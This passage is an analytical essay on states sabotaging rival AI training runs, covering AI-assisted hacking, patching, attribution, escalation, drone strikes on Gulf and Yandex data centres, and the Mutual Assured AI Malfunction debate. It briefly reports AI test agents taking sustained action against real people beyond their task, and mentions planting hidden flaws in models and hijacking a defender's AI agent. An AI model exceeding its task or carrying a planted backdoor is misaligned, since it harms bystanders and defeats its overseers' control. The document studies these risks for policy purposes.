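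In practice, defenders don't repair every flaw immediately. If a share $u$ of the flaws they know about is still unrepaired, the attacker can use a given flaw with probability $p\,[1-(1-u)\,p]$. The table shows the results of both formulas for a system with 20 flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if repairs are immediate | Usable flaws if a tenth of known ones are still open |
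|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The defender's late advantage depends as much on repairing flaws as on finding them. If flaws are repaired immediately and both sides search very well, the system is as safe as it was when hardly anyone could find a flaw. But if repairs are slow, the attacker ends up with about two usable flaws however well the defender searches.

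It is hard to say where AI developers stand on this curve. Amodei's 18,000 repaired issues and the undergraduates' dozen zero-days suggest that many flaws remain, which would mean better search still helps attackers. Developers also keep introducing flaws as they write new code. For example, a research team that changes its training software every day adds flaws while its security team removes them.

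### Slow repairs

In its 2026 annual report, the NCSC found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the agency also expects hackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old equipment on a large scale by 2028. Much of that equipment belongs to energy companies, which can't easily update it or switch it off.

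A frontier developer can fix its software within hours if it has to, but the utility that powers its data centre may need years to fix its own. AI could therefore make a developer's network harder to enter and its electricity easier to cut. An attacker who only wants to stop a run might attack the power supply instead.

Defenders also have trouble deciding quickly enough to stop an intrusion that takes minutes. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a system offline "can still take an hour".

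AI developers have an unusual advantage in using automated defenses, because pausing a training run loses little time. A hospital can't let security software shut down its network every time it detects a possible attack, but a developer that can restart in ten minutes could let the software stop a run several times a day and still finish a 90-day run only a few days late. This works best where training has its own network, because customers would notice if the software also shut down the service that answers their questions.

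### Early access

When attackers and defenders search for flaws with the same model, they tend to find the same ones, and whoever searches first has the advantage. Developers can give defenders that advantage through early access to new models. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations.

Defenders' head start lasts until attackers get an equally good model. In mid-2026 AISI estimated that a leading open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from the first nine months of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. Attackers can remove such a model's safeguards, and nobody can cut off their access to it.

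A shorter head start does little harm to a defender that repairs flaws quickly, while a slow defender is badly exposed either way. Suppose a company repairs half of its remaining flaws every month. It would have 0.4 per cent left after eight months, the middle of AISI's earlier range, and about 2 per cent after five and a half months, the middle of the later one. A company that needs six months to repair half would have 40 per cent left after eight months and 53 per cent after five and a half.

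A state that stole an unreleased model could end the defenders' head start at once, because it would have the same tool and might find flaws they had discovered but not yet fixed. Protecting the weights of a model that is good at hacking therefore also protects everyone whose software the model can break.

### Who gains most?

Strong states such as the United States, China and Russia already have skilled hackers, so AI mostly lets them pursue more targets at once and watch each for longer. It may give weaker states a level of skill they never had.

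An invented example shows how different these gains could be. A strong state with the 20 per cent chance per attempt used earlier has a 67 per cent chance of getting in within five attempts. If AI lets it make 20 attempts, that rises to 99 per cent. A weak state with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting in within five. If AI raises its chance per attempt to 10 per cent and lets it make 20 attempts, its overall chance rises to 88 per cent, close to the strong state's 99 per cent.

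The example is exaggerated because it treats the attempts as independent. Twenty copies of one model will often fail for the same reason, especially against a company that has tested its defences with a better model. The strongest states also have resources that AI doesn't supply, such as agents inside companies, access to suppliers and the ability to intercept communications. AI is likely to narrow the gap between these states and other attackers less for attacks on frontier developers than for attacks on ordinary targets.

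Computing power also limits attackers, though they can steal it. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found China-linked hackers running AI on their victims' cloud computers. Running AI there also hides the hackers' activity from the companies that provide AI models.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that smaller powers will find autonomous hacking systems especially attractive. A country that can't afford nuclear weapons could use such systems to threaten an enemy's infrastructure with automatic attacks, even after losing its own leaders. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to deploy these systems before testing them fully, which would endanger the power supply of data centres, among much else. But most weaker states would still have little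 reason to sabotage a particular training run. For an AI developer, a better-equipped North Korea probably means more theft and extortion.

Attackers also have to control their own AI. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls. A government that sent such agents into a rival's data centre could not be sure they would attack only the training run.

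### How the leader's defences shorten a rival's window

The developer with the best model can use it on its own network months before a rival has anything similar. The developer can use it to search its software for flaws, watch its machines around the clock and look for intruders already inside. The faster models improve, the more a lead of a given length is worth. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, a 7-month lead means a model that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the rival's can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the same lead means tasks about 2.8 times as long.

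A rival considering sabotage may therefore expect its chances of success to fall. In the earlier example of a worthwhile attack, the chance of success was 50 per cent and the break-even point was 30 per cent. If improving defences halved that chance every six months, the attack would stop being worthwhile after about four and a half months. The rival would have to decide before it knew whether the new model was as dangerous as it feared.

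Prepositioning increases the pressure to act soon. A state that has spent years gaining covert access to a developer could lose all of it in the week the developer starts using a new model to search its own systems for intruders. A state that expects this has to use its access soon or accept losing it. The same reasoning applies to American access in China if a Chinese developer takes the lead.

Governments that are behind in AI can also see the leader's closed models as a threat to their own defence. Chen Yixin complained about such models in the article where he warned of their hacking abilities. A country without access to the best models can't use them to repair its own infrastructure, so it may feel more exposed while its options for attack shrink.

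The window may not close as quickly as this suggests. The rival's attack tools improve too, and if the rival copies or steals the leader's models, the leader's advantage in defence shrinks. The leader also has to use its models for security, which takes computing power and staff that it would rather use for research. Giving AI agents broad access to its code and machines creates a new danger, because an attacker who took control of an agent would gain the same access.

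A rival would find it hard to tell how quickly it was losing the chance to attack. Developers publish little about their defences, and the known tests involve simulated companies without security staff. A government that overestimated the leader's progress might attack early for fear that it soon couldn't, while one that underestimated it might wait for a better opportunity and find that its access no longer worked.

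## What would an attack risk, and when would a state use physical force instead?

A government that attacks a training run will probably lose its access to the developer's network, and so stop learning about the rival's progress just when it most wants to know whether the attack worked.

An intruder who only spies can keep access for years, but a saboteur could lose similar access within days. Lee describes a contractor group that operated from May 2018 to June 2026, working for a Chinese company whose clients included the army and the Ministry of State Security. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind the group's tools.

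The attacker may also lose its tools. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, notes that cyber capabilities often lose value once an opponent learns of them, because the opponent can fix the flaws they rely on. The opponent can also reuse the tools. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA hacking tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked them, and that it might have copied them from an American attack it had observed.

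### Attribution and reprisals

Attribution, or establishing who carried out an operation, usually takes weeks or months. The dates below are when the United States formally blamed another government.

| Operation | Time until formal attribution | Main public response |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | Under 4 weeks | Sanctions on North Korea |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About 7½ months | Sanctions on Russia, later criminal charges |
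| SolarWinds, discovered December 2020 | About 4 months | Sanctions on Russia, expulsion of ten diplomats |
| Viasat, February 2022 | About 2½ months | Joint condemnation with allies |

Governments often know who was responsible for a cyberattack before they say so publicly, and they need less proof for secret retaliation than for a criminal charge. A frontier developer would also have few suspects, since only a handful of states could corrupt a training run and fewer would want to. But a short list makes it easier to frame one of the suspects. The Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted clues that pointed to North Korea, and a third country could try to make Washington and Beijing blame each other in the same way.

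Sanctions would hurt both the United States and China. China still buys some American technology, and in 2025 it answered American trade measures by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

The victim could also retaliate by sabotaging the attacker's training. This threat would restrain the United States or China more than North Korea, because they have more valuable training runs to lose. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) argues that such retaliation is difficult, because the victim may not have a suitable operation ready and can't be sure what effect it will have. A victim without access to the systems of the attacker's AI developers might need months to gain it. States can therefore use prepositioning to prepare for retaliation as well as for a first attack.

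The cost $C$ in the earlier test of when an attack pays has several parts. Let $K$ be the value of the access and tools the attacker loses, $a$ the chance that the victim identifies it, $R$ the cost of ordinary reprisals, $e$ the chance that identification leads to war, and $W$ the loss from a war. Then

$$C = K + a\,(R + eW)$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that $K = 1$, $R = 4$, $e$ is 1 per cent and $W = 500$. The cost is then $1 + 9a$, and an attack with an expected benefit of 5 is worthwhile only if the chance of identification is below 44 per cent. If the chance of war doubles to 2 per cent, that limit falls to 29 per cent. A government's decision could therefore depend on a difference of one percentage point in a probability that nobody can measure.

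### What surveys and war games have found

Past cyberattacks have rarely escalated conflicts. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* cites research that found only two observable operations that did, Stuxnet and a 2014 attack on a German steel mill. Iran responded to Stuxnet with cyberattacks on American banks, which had little effect, and on Saudi Aramco. Israel had been demanding an air strike on Natanz, the nuclear site Stuxnet sabotaged, so in that sense Stuxnet replaced a more dangerous attack.

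In experiments reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider also found that Americans were less willing to have their country retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against an attack that did the same damage by other means. They call this a firebreak, a gap that keeps a conflict from spreading from one kind of weapon to another.

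The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports on a war game and a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52 per cent of respondents chose to calm the crisis, 30 per cent a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent offensive escalation. In the war game, players representing China tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. The survey respondents were not ministers managing a real crisis, but Schneider had earlier reviewed six American war games held between 2011 and 2016 and found that officials and officers were also reluctant to answer serious cyberattacks with force.

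*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a larger war game, with 580 players, that included nuclear weapons. Some teams received a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not push players into using nuclear weapons early. Teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much were more worrying, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. If the same holds for AI, a government that overrates its own hackers may be more dangerous than one that fears being hacked.

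### Would a vital target be different?

Much of this evidence comes from attacks that did limited damage. States also choose their targets, and they have probably avoided those most likely to start a war. The lack of escalation therefore partly reflects the attackers' caution, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if a state were less careful.

The size of the financial loss is not the main difference. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts the cost of an AI data centre at no less than $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, but sabotage that only ruins a run leaves the building and chips intact. If the equipment lasts five years, a 90-day run that occupied a whole gigawatt would use up

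$$\$50\text{ billion} \times \frac{90}{5 \times 365} \approx \$2.5\text{ billion}$$

plus electricity and staff. NotPetya caused about four times that loss, and its known consequences for Russia were sanctions and criminal charges. Nobody would die in the failure of a training run either. A survey experiment by Ryan Shandler and colleagues (2021) in the United States, Britain and Israel found that only deadly cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation.

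Borghard and Lonergan expect military replies to cyberattacks to be rare because those attacks can't do very serious harm. An attack on a training run could be different if the run's owner believes national power depends on it. A government that thought it had just lost a decisive lead would consider the harm very serious. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict* finds the risk of escalation greatest when a cyber operation affects a state's ability to fight, especially during a war. The finding rests on hypothetical scenarios, but it implies that sabotage becomes more dangerous as armed forces come to rely on AI, and more dangerous still during a crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

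A cyberattack could escalate a conflict by mistake. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a nuclear power might wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack, for instance because it mistook spying for an attack or because malware spread to them from other military systems. Cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers also serve armed forces. An attacker trying to stop a training run could accidentally disable a military customer's systems, and the victim would have no way of knowing it was an accident.

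The calm record may still be compatible with these fears. According to *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), cyber operations let states compete without fighting in quiet times but can invite war in an acute crisis. The surveys and past cases are most informative about quiet times, while a government is most likely to fear a rival's breakthrough in a crisis.

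### Where the law draws the line

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other and permits self-defence against an "armed attack", but it does not mention computers. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by an international group of legal experts, proposes judging a cyber operation by its scale and effects. An operation that caused the kind of damage a bomb would cause would count as a use of force. The experts agreed that Stuxnet met this test because it broke centrifuges, but disagreed about whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack.

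An operation that deleted checkpoints or secretly spoiled a model would probably not count as a use of force, because it would cause no physical damage, but it could still be illegal. Many governments would call it a violation of sovereignty, though Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. It might also break the ban on intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other has the right to decide for itself. It is unsettled whether delaying a private company's project coerces its government. Spying on the company, by contrast, breaks no general rule of international law.

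The victim of such an operation could respond with countermeasures. These are acts that would otherwise be illegal, and they must be proportionate, avoid force and aim to make the attacker stop. Temporarily disrupting the attacker's own training might qualify, but ruining it out of revenge would not.

An attack that destroyed transformers or thousands of chips would look more like Stuxnet. The American position matters here because the United States holds that any illegal use of force gives the victim a right to defend itself, while most governments limit that right to graver uses of force. France and the Netherlands also accept that very severe economic damage might count as a use of force or even an armed attack, which could include a ruined training run if the losses were large enough.

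*Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defence institute RUSI, advises governments to balance ambiguity with credible signals about which cyber operations would cross a red line. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have said publicly whether an attack on AI training would cross one. An attacker could therefore misjudge how the victim would respond, even if both were familiar with the same law.

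### Hidden sabotage makes a poor warning

An integrity attack carries less risk of retaliation than an attack that stops a run, because the victim may never learn of the attack. In the formula above, a low $a$ removes most of the downside for the attacker. But a developer that blames bad luck for a disappointing model has no reason to change its plans and will start another run.

Sabotage works as a warning only if the victim knows who did it and what would prevent another attack. The attacker could send a private message afterwards, but it would give up the protection of secrecy, and the victim could use the message to find out how the attack worked. War on the Rocks contrasts such attacks with missiles, which a state can test in front of its rivals and still use later.

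Secrecy can also help the victim back down. Israel stayed publicly silent for more than ten years after it bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. This put Syria's president under less pressure to retaliate. A developer and its government might likewise prefer to call sabotage a technical fault. But an attack that both sides keep secret warns only the people who know about it, so it does not discourage other countries.

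### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, in the first days of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near a third data centre, in Bahrain, also damaged it. Amazon confirmed the damage within days and warned that recovery would be slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

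These cloud facilities ran banking apps and company software for customers in the region, and there is no public sign that they were training a frontier model. Amazon divides its Emirati operation into three zones so that one can fail without the others. The drones seriously impaired two zones at once, and services in the third that depended on those two also had trouble, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Fires, power cuts and the water used to put out the fires added to the damage.

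More than six months later, the Abu Dhabi and Bahrain facilities were still mostly offline. The Wall Street Journal counted over 130 disrupted services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored in each. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported that some customers in both countries had permanently lost data. A second Bahraini site was damaged in April, and Iran fired missiles at Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in July. Because the attacks continued, the length of the outage does not show how long one drone strike can disable a facility.

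Iran justified the July attack by saying that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). The law of war allows attacks on objects that make an effective contribution to military action, if destroying them brings a definite military advantage. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made Gulf data centres targets by using the same cloud for civilian and military work. It cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. These reports do not establish that any of this work ran in the buildings Iran hit. The United States also attacked an Iranian data centre, and CNN counted at least five that the two sides had hit by August.

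Planned AI projects have been affected less than the damage might suggest. The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi designed to draw 5 gigawatts, with OpenAI as its first tenant. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September that officials would probably spread most of the campus across the country, and were considering air defences and underground halls. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, was going ahead with extra protection. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease, though OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that, as of late October, construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had mostly continued despite much higher insurance costs.

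### A strike on machines that train AI

A closer precedent came in October 2026, when drones hit two data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading AI company. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* reports that the first, at Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train its models. Yandex is not a frontier developer, but these strikes reached the machines that train a country's leading models.

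Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, did not explicitly claim the strikes. But he said Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres and that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion", according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. There is no sign that Ukraine meant to prevent an AI breakthrough.

Reports disagree about the damage. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) said that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three supercomputers, and that cleaning them could take months and replacing their chips could take years. Eleven days later, Yandex said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has a reason to play down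 the damage, but it also knows more about it than outside experts do. Even by Yandex's account, the machines were not yet back online 18 days after the first strike.

In November Yandex said it had restored 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). It could not restore the rest because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform.

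### Choosing between hackers and missiles

A physical attack does more lasting damage than most cyberattacks, but it is harder to deny and much more likely to start a war. The risk depends as much on where the target is as on which weapon the state uses.

| | Cyberattack | Strike in a third country | Strike inside the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Months or years, unless access already exists | Short for a state with missiles or drones in range | Short for missiles, long for a covert operation |
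| Typical disruption | Hours to weeks, longer if backups or equipment are lost | Months | Months |
| Deniability | Often good at first | Poor for missiles, better for agents | Poor for missiles, better for agents |
| Reach | Any distance, and every site that runs the same software | Sites within range | Very few states could do it openly |
| Main danger | Exposure, or spread to other victims | War with the host and perhaps its allies | War between nuclear powers |

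To hit a data center with a missile, a state needs only its location, which satellites can supply. The state doesn't need years of access or an understanding of the developer's code, and the developer can't stop a missile with a software update. But a strike damages only one site, so a developer with a good checkpoint and spare chips elsewhere can continue the training run. If a state wants a delay of a few weeks, a strike is far riskier than a cyberattack and may not achieve more.

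A state could also send agents to sabotage a site, a middle course between a cyberattack and an open military strike. In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf electricity substation in California and damaged 17 transformers. The repairs took 27 days, and the authorities have never publicly identified the attackers. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but a data centre with a single supply line might lose power in a similar attack.

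An attack on an American company's data centre abroad is primarily an attack on the host country. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice found that an attack on an American-owned ship under another country's flag was not in itself an attack on the United States. By analogy, the United States would have a weaker legal claim to strike back for an attack on a data centre in Abu Dhabi than for one in Texas, unless the United Arab Emirates asked for help. It would also face less political pressure to respond, especially if no Americans died.

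An open strike inside the United States or China would hit a nuclear power that could not be sure whether more missiles would follow. Nuclear weapons do not always prevent such strikes. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia by truck and used them against bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) cites this operation among recent signs that conventional and nuclear forces are becoming harder to keep apart in war. But Russia had already been attacking Ukraine for more than three years, so Ukraine had much less to lose than a government at peace.

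A state at peace would therefore have reason to prefer a cyberattack on a target inside a nuclear-armed rival, and to consider physical force mainly once a war had begun. A data centre in a third country is more exposed to physical attack, particularly if the rival has put a large share of its computing power there. Better network security could increase that exposure, because a government that can no longer get in through the network may consider attacking the building instead.

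## Can threats of sabotage keep rivals in check, and what are the alternatives?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that fear of sabotage could prevent the kind of race that would make sabotage attractive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in March 2025, and researchers at RAND, IAPS and MIRI soon raised objections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

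### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the two fears described earlier, that the only state with superintelligence might dominate the others, perhaps with new weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of the system. Other states would therefore sabotage the project. They could do so because the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, most developers have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A leading state that foresees this has a reason not to try for dominance.

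Escalating in steps, from espionage to covert sabotage to strikes on data centres, would give the leader several chances to back down and let the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect this standoff to be stable on its own. They want states to tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, and to open their data centres to inspection. They also want states to avoid protecting an AI project so heavily that rivals see this as preparation for dominance.

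Despite its name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each side kept weapons that could survive a first strike, so attacking first was pointless. Under MAIM, states would attack before a rival has done anything with its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

In the IAPS analysis, Oscar Delaney adds two claims to the one he puts at 70 per cent, that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If it does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does attack, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is

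$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 25\%$$

If each estimate were ten points higher, the result would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent. The claims also affect one another, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard. Even if MAIM is likely, Delaney thinks whether it is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help to make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China.

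### A line that developers cross by degrees

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja would make the trigger fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They distinguish this from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers.

One could turn into the other gradually. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) calls this a "salami slicing" problem, because a state that advances in small steps never gives its rival a clear reason to act, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, adds that developers can approach the line unintentionally, since a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says AI coding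 agents are so important to AI engineering that an early stage of this process has arguably begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid to find out where the limit is. Delaney similarly points out that Russian aircraft keep some distance from NATO countries even though nobody has announced exactly when NATO would shoot.

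The comparison is only partly convincing. A government that attacks a power grid knows what it is doing, and it loses little by staying far below the limit. An AI company approaches the limit by doing its ordinary work, and it would have to give up some of its most valuable research to stay far below it. A vague threat is therefore likely to produce less caution in AI than it does with power grids. Hendrycks and Khoja show that deterrence can work without a precise limit, but their argument depends on the two governments talking often about what each finds alarming.

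### Seeing into a rival's project

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM within days of its publication, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A year later, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalled that the three had doubted intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with growing paranoia.

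False alarms would be common if the dangerous event were rare. Suppose that a rival is really running an intelligence recursion in 5 per cent of the months in which spies look for one. The spies detect it 80 per cent of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other months. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%$$

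A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong roughly 70% of the time. This figure is hypothetical, but mistaken attacks would remain a problem unless spies almost never raised a false alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government could misread its rival even without such a doctrine. But a government that has publicly promised to attack if it sees certain signs will find it harder to wait for better evidence, because waiting would make its next threat less believable.

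They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would improve the intelligence. Abecassis finds this circular. A state that threatens to attack if a rival crosses a particular line must be able to detect the crossing, but it may not be able to do so without the inspections it hopes to gain by making the threat. He thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening something else, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, which other states would treat as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. That could avoid the circularity, but in its early years the regime would depend on the unreliable intelligence that worries RAND.

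Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Covert sabotage could add to the confusion. A state that did not know its systems were compromised might enter a crisis expecting to win, while its rival expected the same.

### Enough time to act

Abecassis notes that some people expect an intelligence recursion to move too quickly for anyone to recognise and stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years. Nobody has seen one, so both positions rest on models and guesswork.

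The speed of AI progress also affects whether an attack is worthwhile. Delaney observes that if progress is very fast, China may not notice in time, while if it is slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. MAIM depends on a pace between the two. Suppose a recursion takes nine months, and a rival needs three months to notice it and one more to decide what to do. That leaves five months for the attack, less than the known preparation time for Russia's 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid. If the recursion takes six weeks, it finishes before the rival notices it.

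A state that wanted to act within months would therefore need access to the developer's systems before the recursion began. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to accept this, since they say preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a cyber command's job even in quiet times. Their answer on speed can work if a recursion takes several months and both sides already have access to each other's systems. But each government would then have to tolerate intruders inside its most important AI companies and trust them not to act too soon. The leader might also use its own AI to remove the intruders just before the rival needed them.

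RAND also argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked may be able to prevent the attack. If the leading side believed this, it would have a reason to hurry, which is the opposite of what MAIM is meant to achieve.

If a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a trigger, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could use inspections to agree on earlier limits. Abecassis prefers earlier limits, for example on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in data centres, because outsiders can see factories and buildings more easily than research. Such limits would leave plenty of time to respond, but they would delay the benefits of AI that MAIM was meant to preserve.

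### How many targets?

Critics at RAND think that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress how vulnerable the largest data centres are. The two sides have partly different aims in mind, since the RAND critics are considering how to stop a country's AI progress and Hendrycks and Khoja how to stop its most advanced project.

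An attacker would have to destroy a large share of the sites to cause a long delay. The earlier formula for losing one of several equal sites can be extended to $k$ of $N$ sites. With $D$ days of the run left, the delay is

$$D \times \frac{k}{N-k}$$

With 45 days left, losing 60 of 100 sites would delay the run by about 68 days. A single training run is hard to spread over so many sites today, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja. But an intelligence recursion could be easier to spread, because thousands of AI researchers working on separate experiments don't need to exchange results at every step. If so, the objection is strongest for intelligence recursion, which is what they want to deter.

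Cyberattacks could avoid the problem by reaching every site that uses the same software. Delaney adds that China might insert a hidden flaw into American models, or only claim to have done so, leaving the United States unable to trust its AI for military work. China could make that claim without access to any data centre, but without proof, American officials might dismiss it as a bluff.

A successful sabotage campaign would slow progress at the frontier for a while, but it is unlikely to stop it for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that researchers would keep finding ways to train models with less computing power and to spread the work more widely. Eventually a developer could pass the old frontier without a huge data centre.

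### Would anyone believe the threat?

A threat is credible only if the rival believes the attacker is able and willing to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney doubt China would be willing, because a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney agrees that strategic thinking can change quickly, but he thinks governments may still find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. He adds that states already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. In peacetime, then, a rival is more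 likely to believe a threat of cyberattacks that would delay its project than a threat of missile strikes that could end it.

A threat of delay may not be enough. Abecassis uses a distinction from the theory of deterrence. A state deters by denial when it persuades its rival that an attempt would fail, and by punishment when it threatens to make the rival suffer even if the attempt succeeds. Let $G$ be the value of a decisive lead to a state that is considering a bid for dominance, $k$ the cost of trying, $P$ the punishment and $m$ the chance that sabotage stops the project. The state will hold back if

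$$m > 1 - \frac{k+P}{G}$$

If $G = 100$, $k = 10$ and there is no punishment, sabotage deters the attempt only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. A punishment of 40 lowers that threshold to 50 per cent. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be so reliable, and concludes that MAIM would have to include attacks on targets outside AI, which carry a much greater risk of war. In tabletop exercises he has taken part in or followed, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI. Progress slowed, but he had not seen sabotage halt it. He warns that this is a small sample.

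RAND similarly argues that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The threat of sabotage might lead developers to avoid especially risky methods, or force them to spend money on protection instead of research. A state that continued despite the threat would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of threats as a way to influence a race, but it gives up much of MAIM's original promise that no state would dare to try for dominance.

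They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. That is true of the fear that a project will fail. But elsewhere in the essay they say that a rival would learn from early, mild attacks that it had crossed a line. A rival can't learn that from an anonymous fault, so an attacker who wants to send the warning can't stay hidden.

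### When only missiles are left

A rival that can no longer break into a developer's network may consider attacking the building instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this would make MAIM dangerously unstable, because it would then depend only on the threat of missile strikes. The rival might also strike the wrong building if the developer had started to hide its work.

The same security would also stop the theft of model weights. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that theft is a mild form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states.

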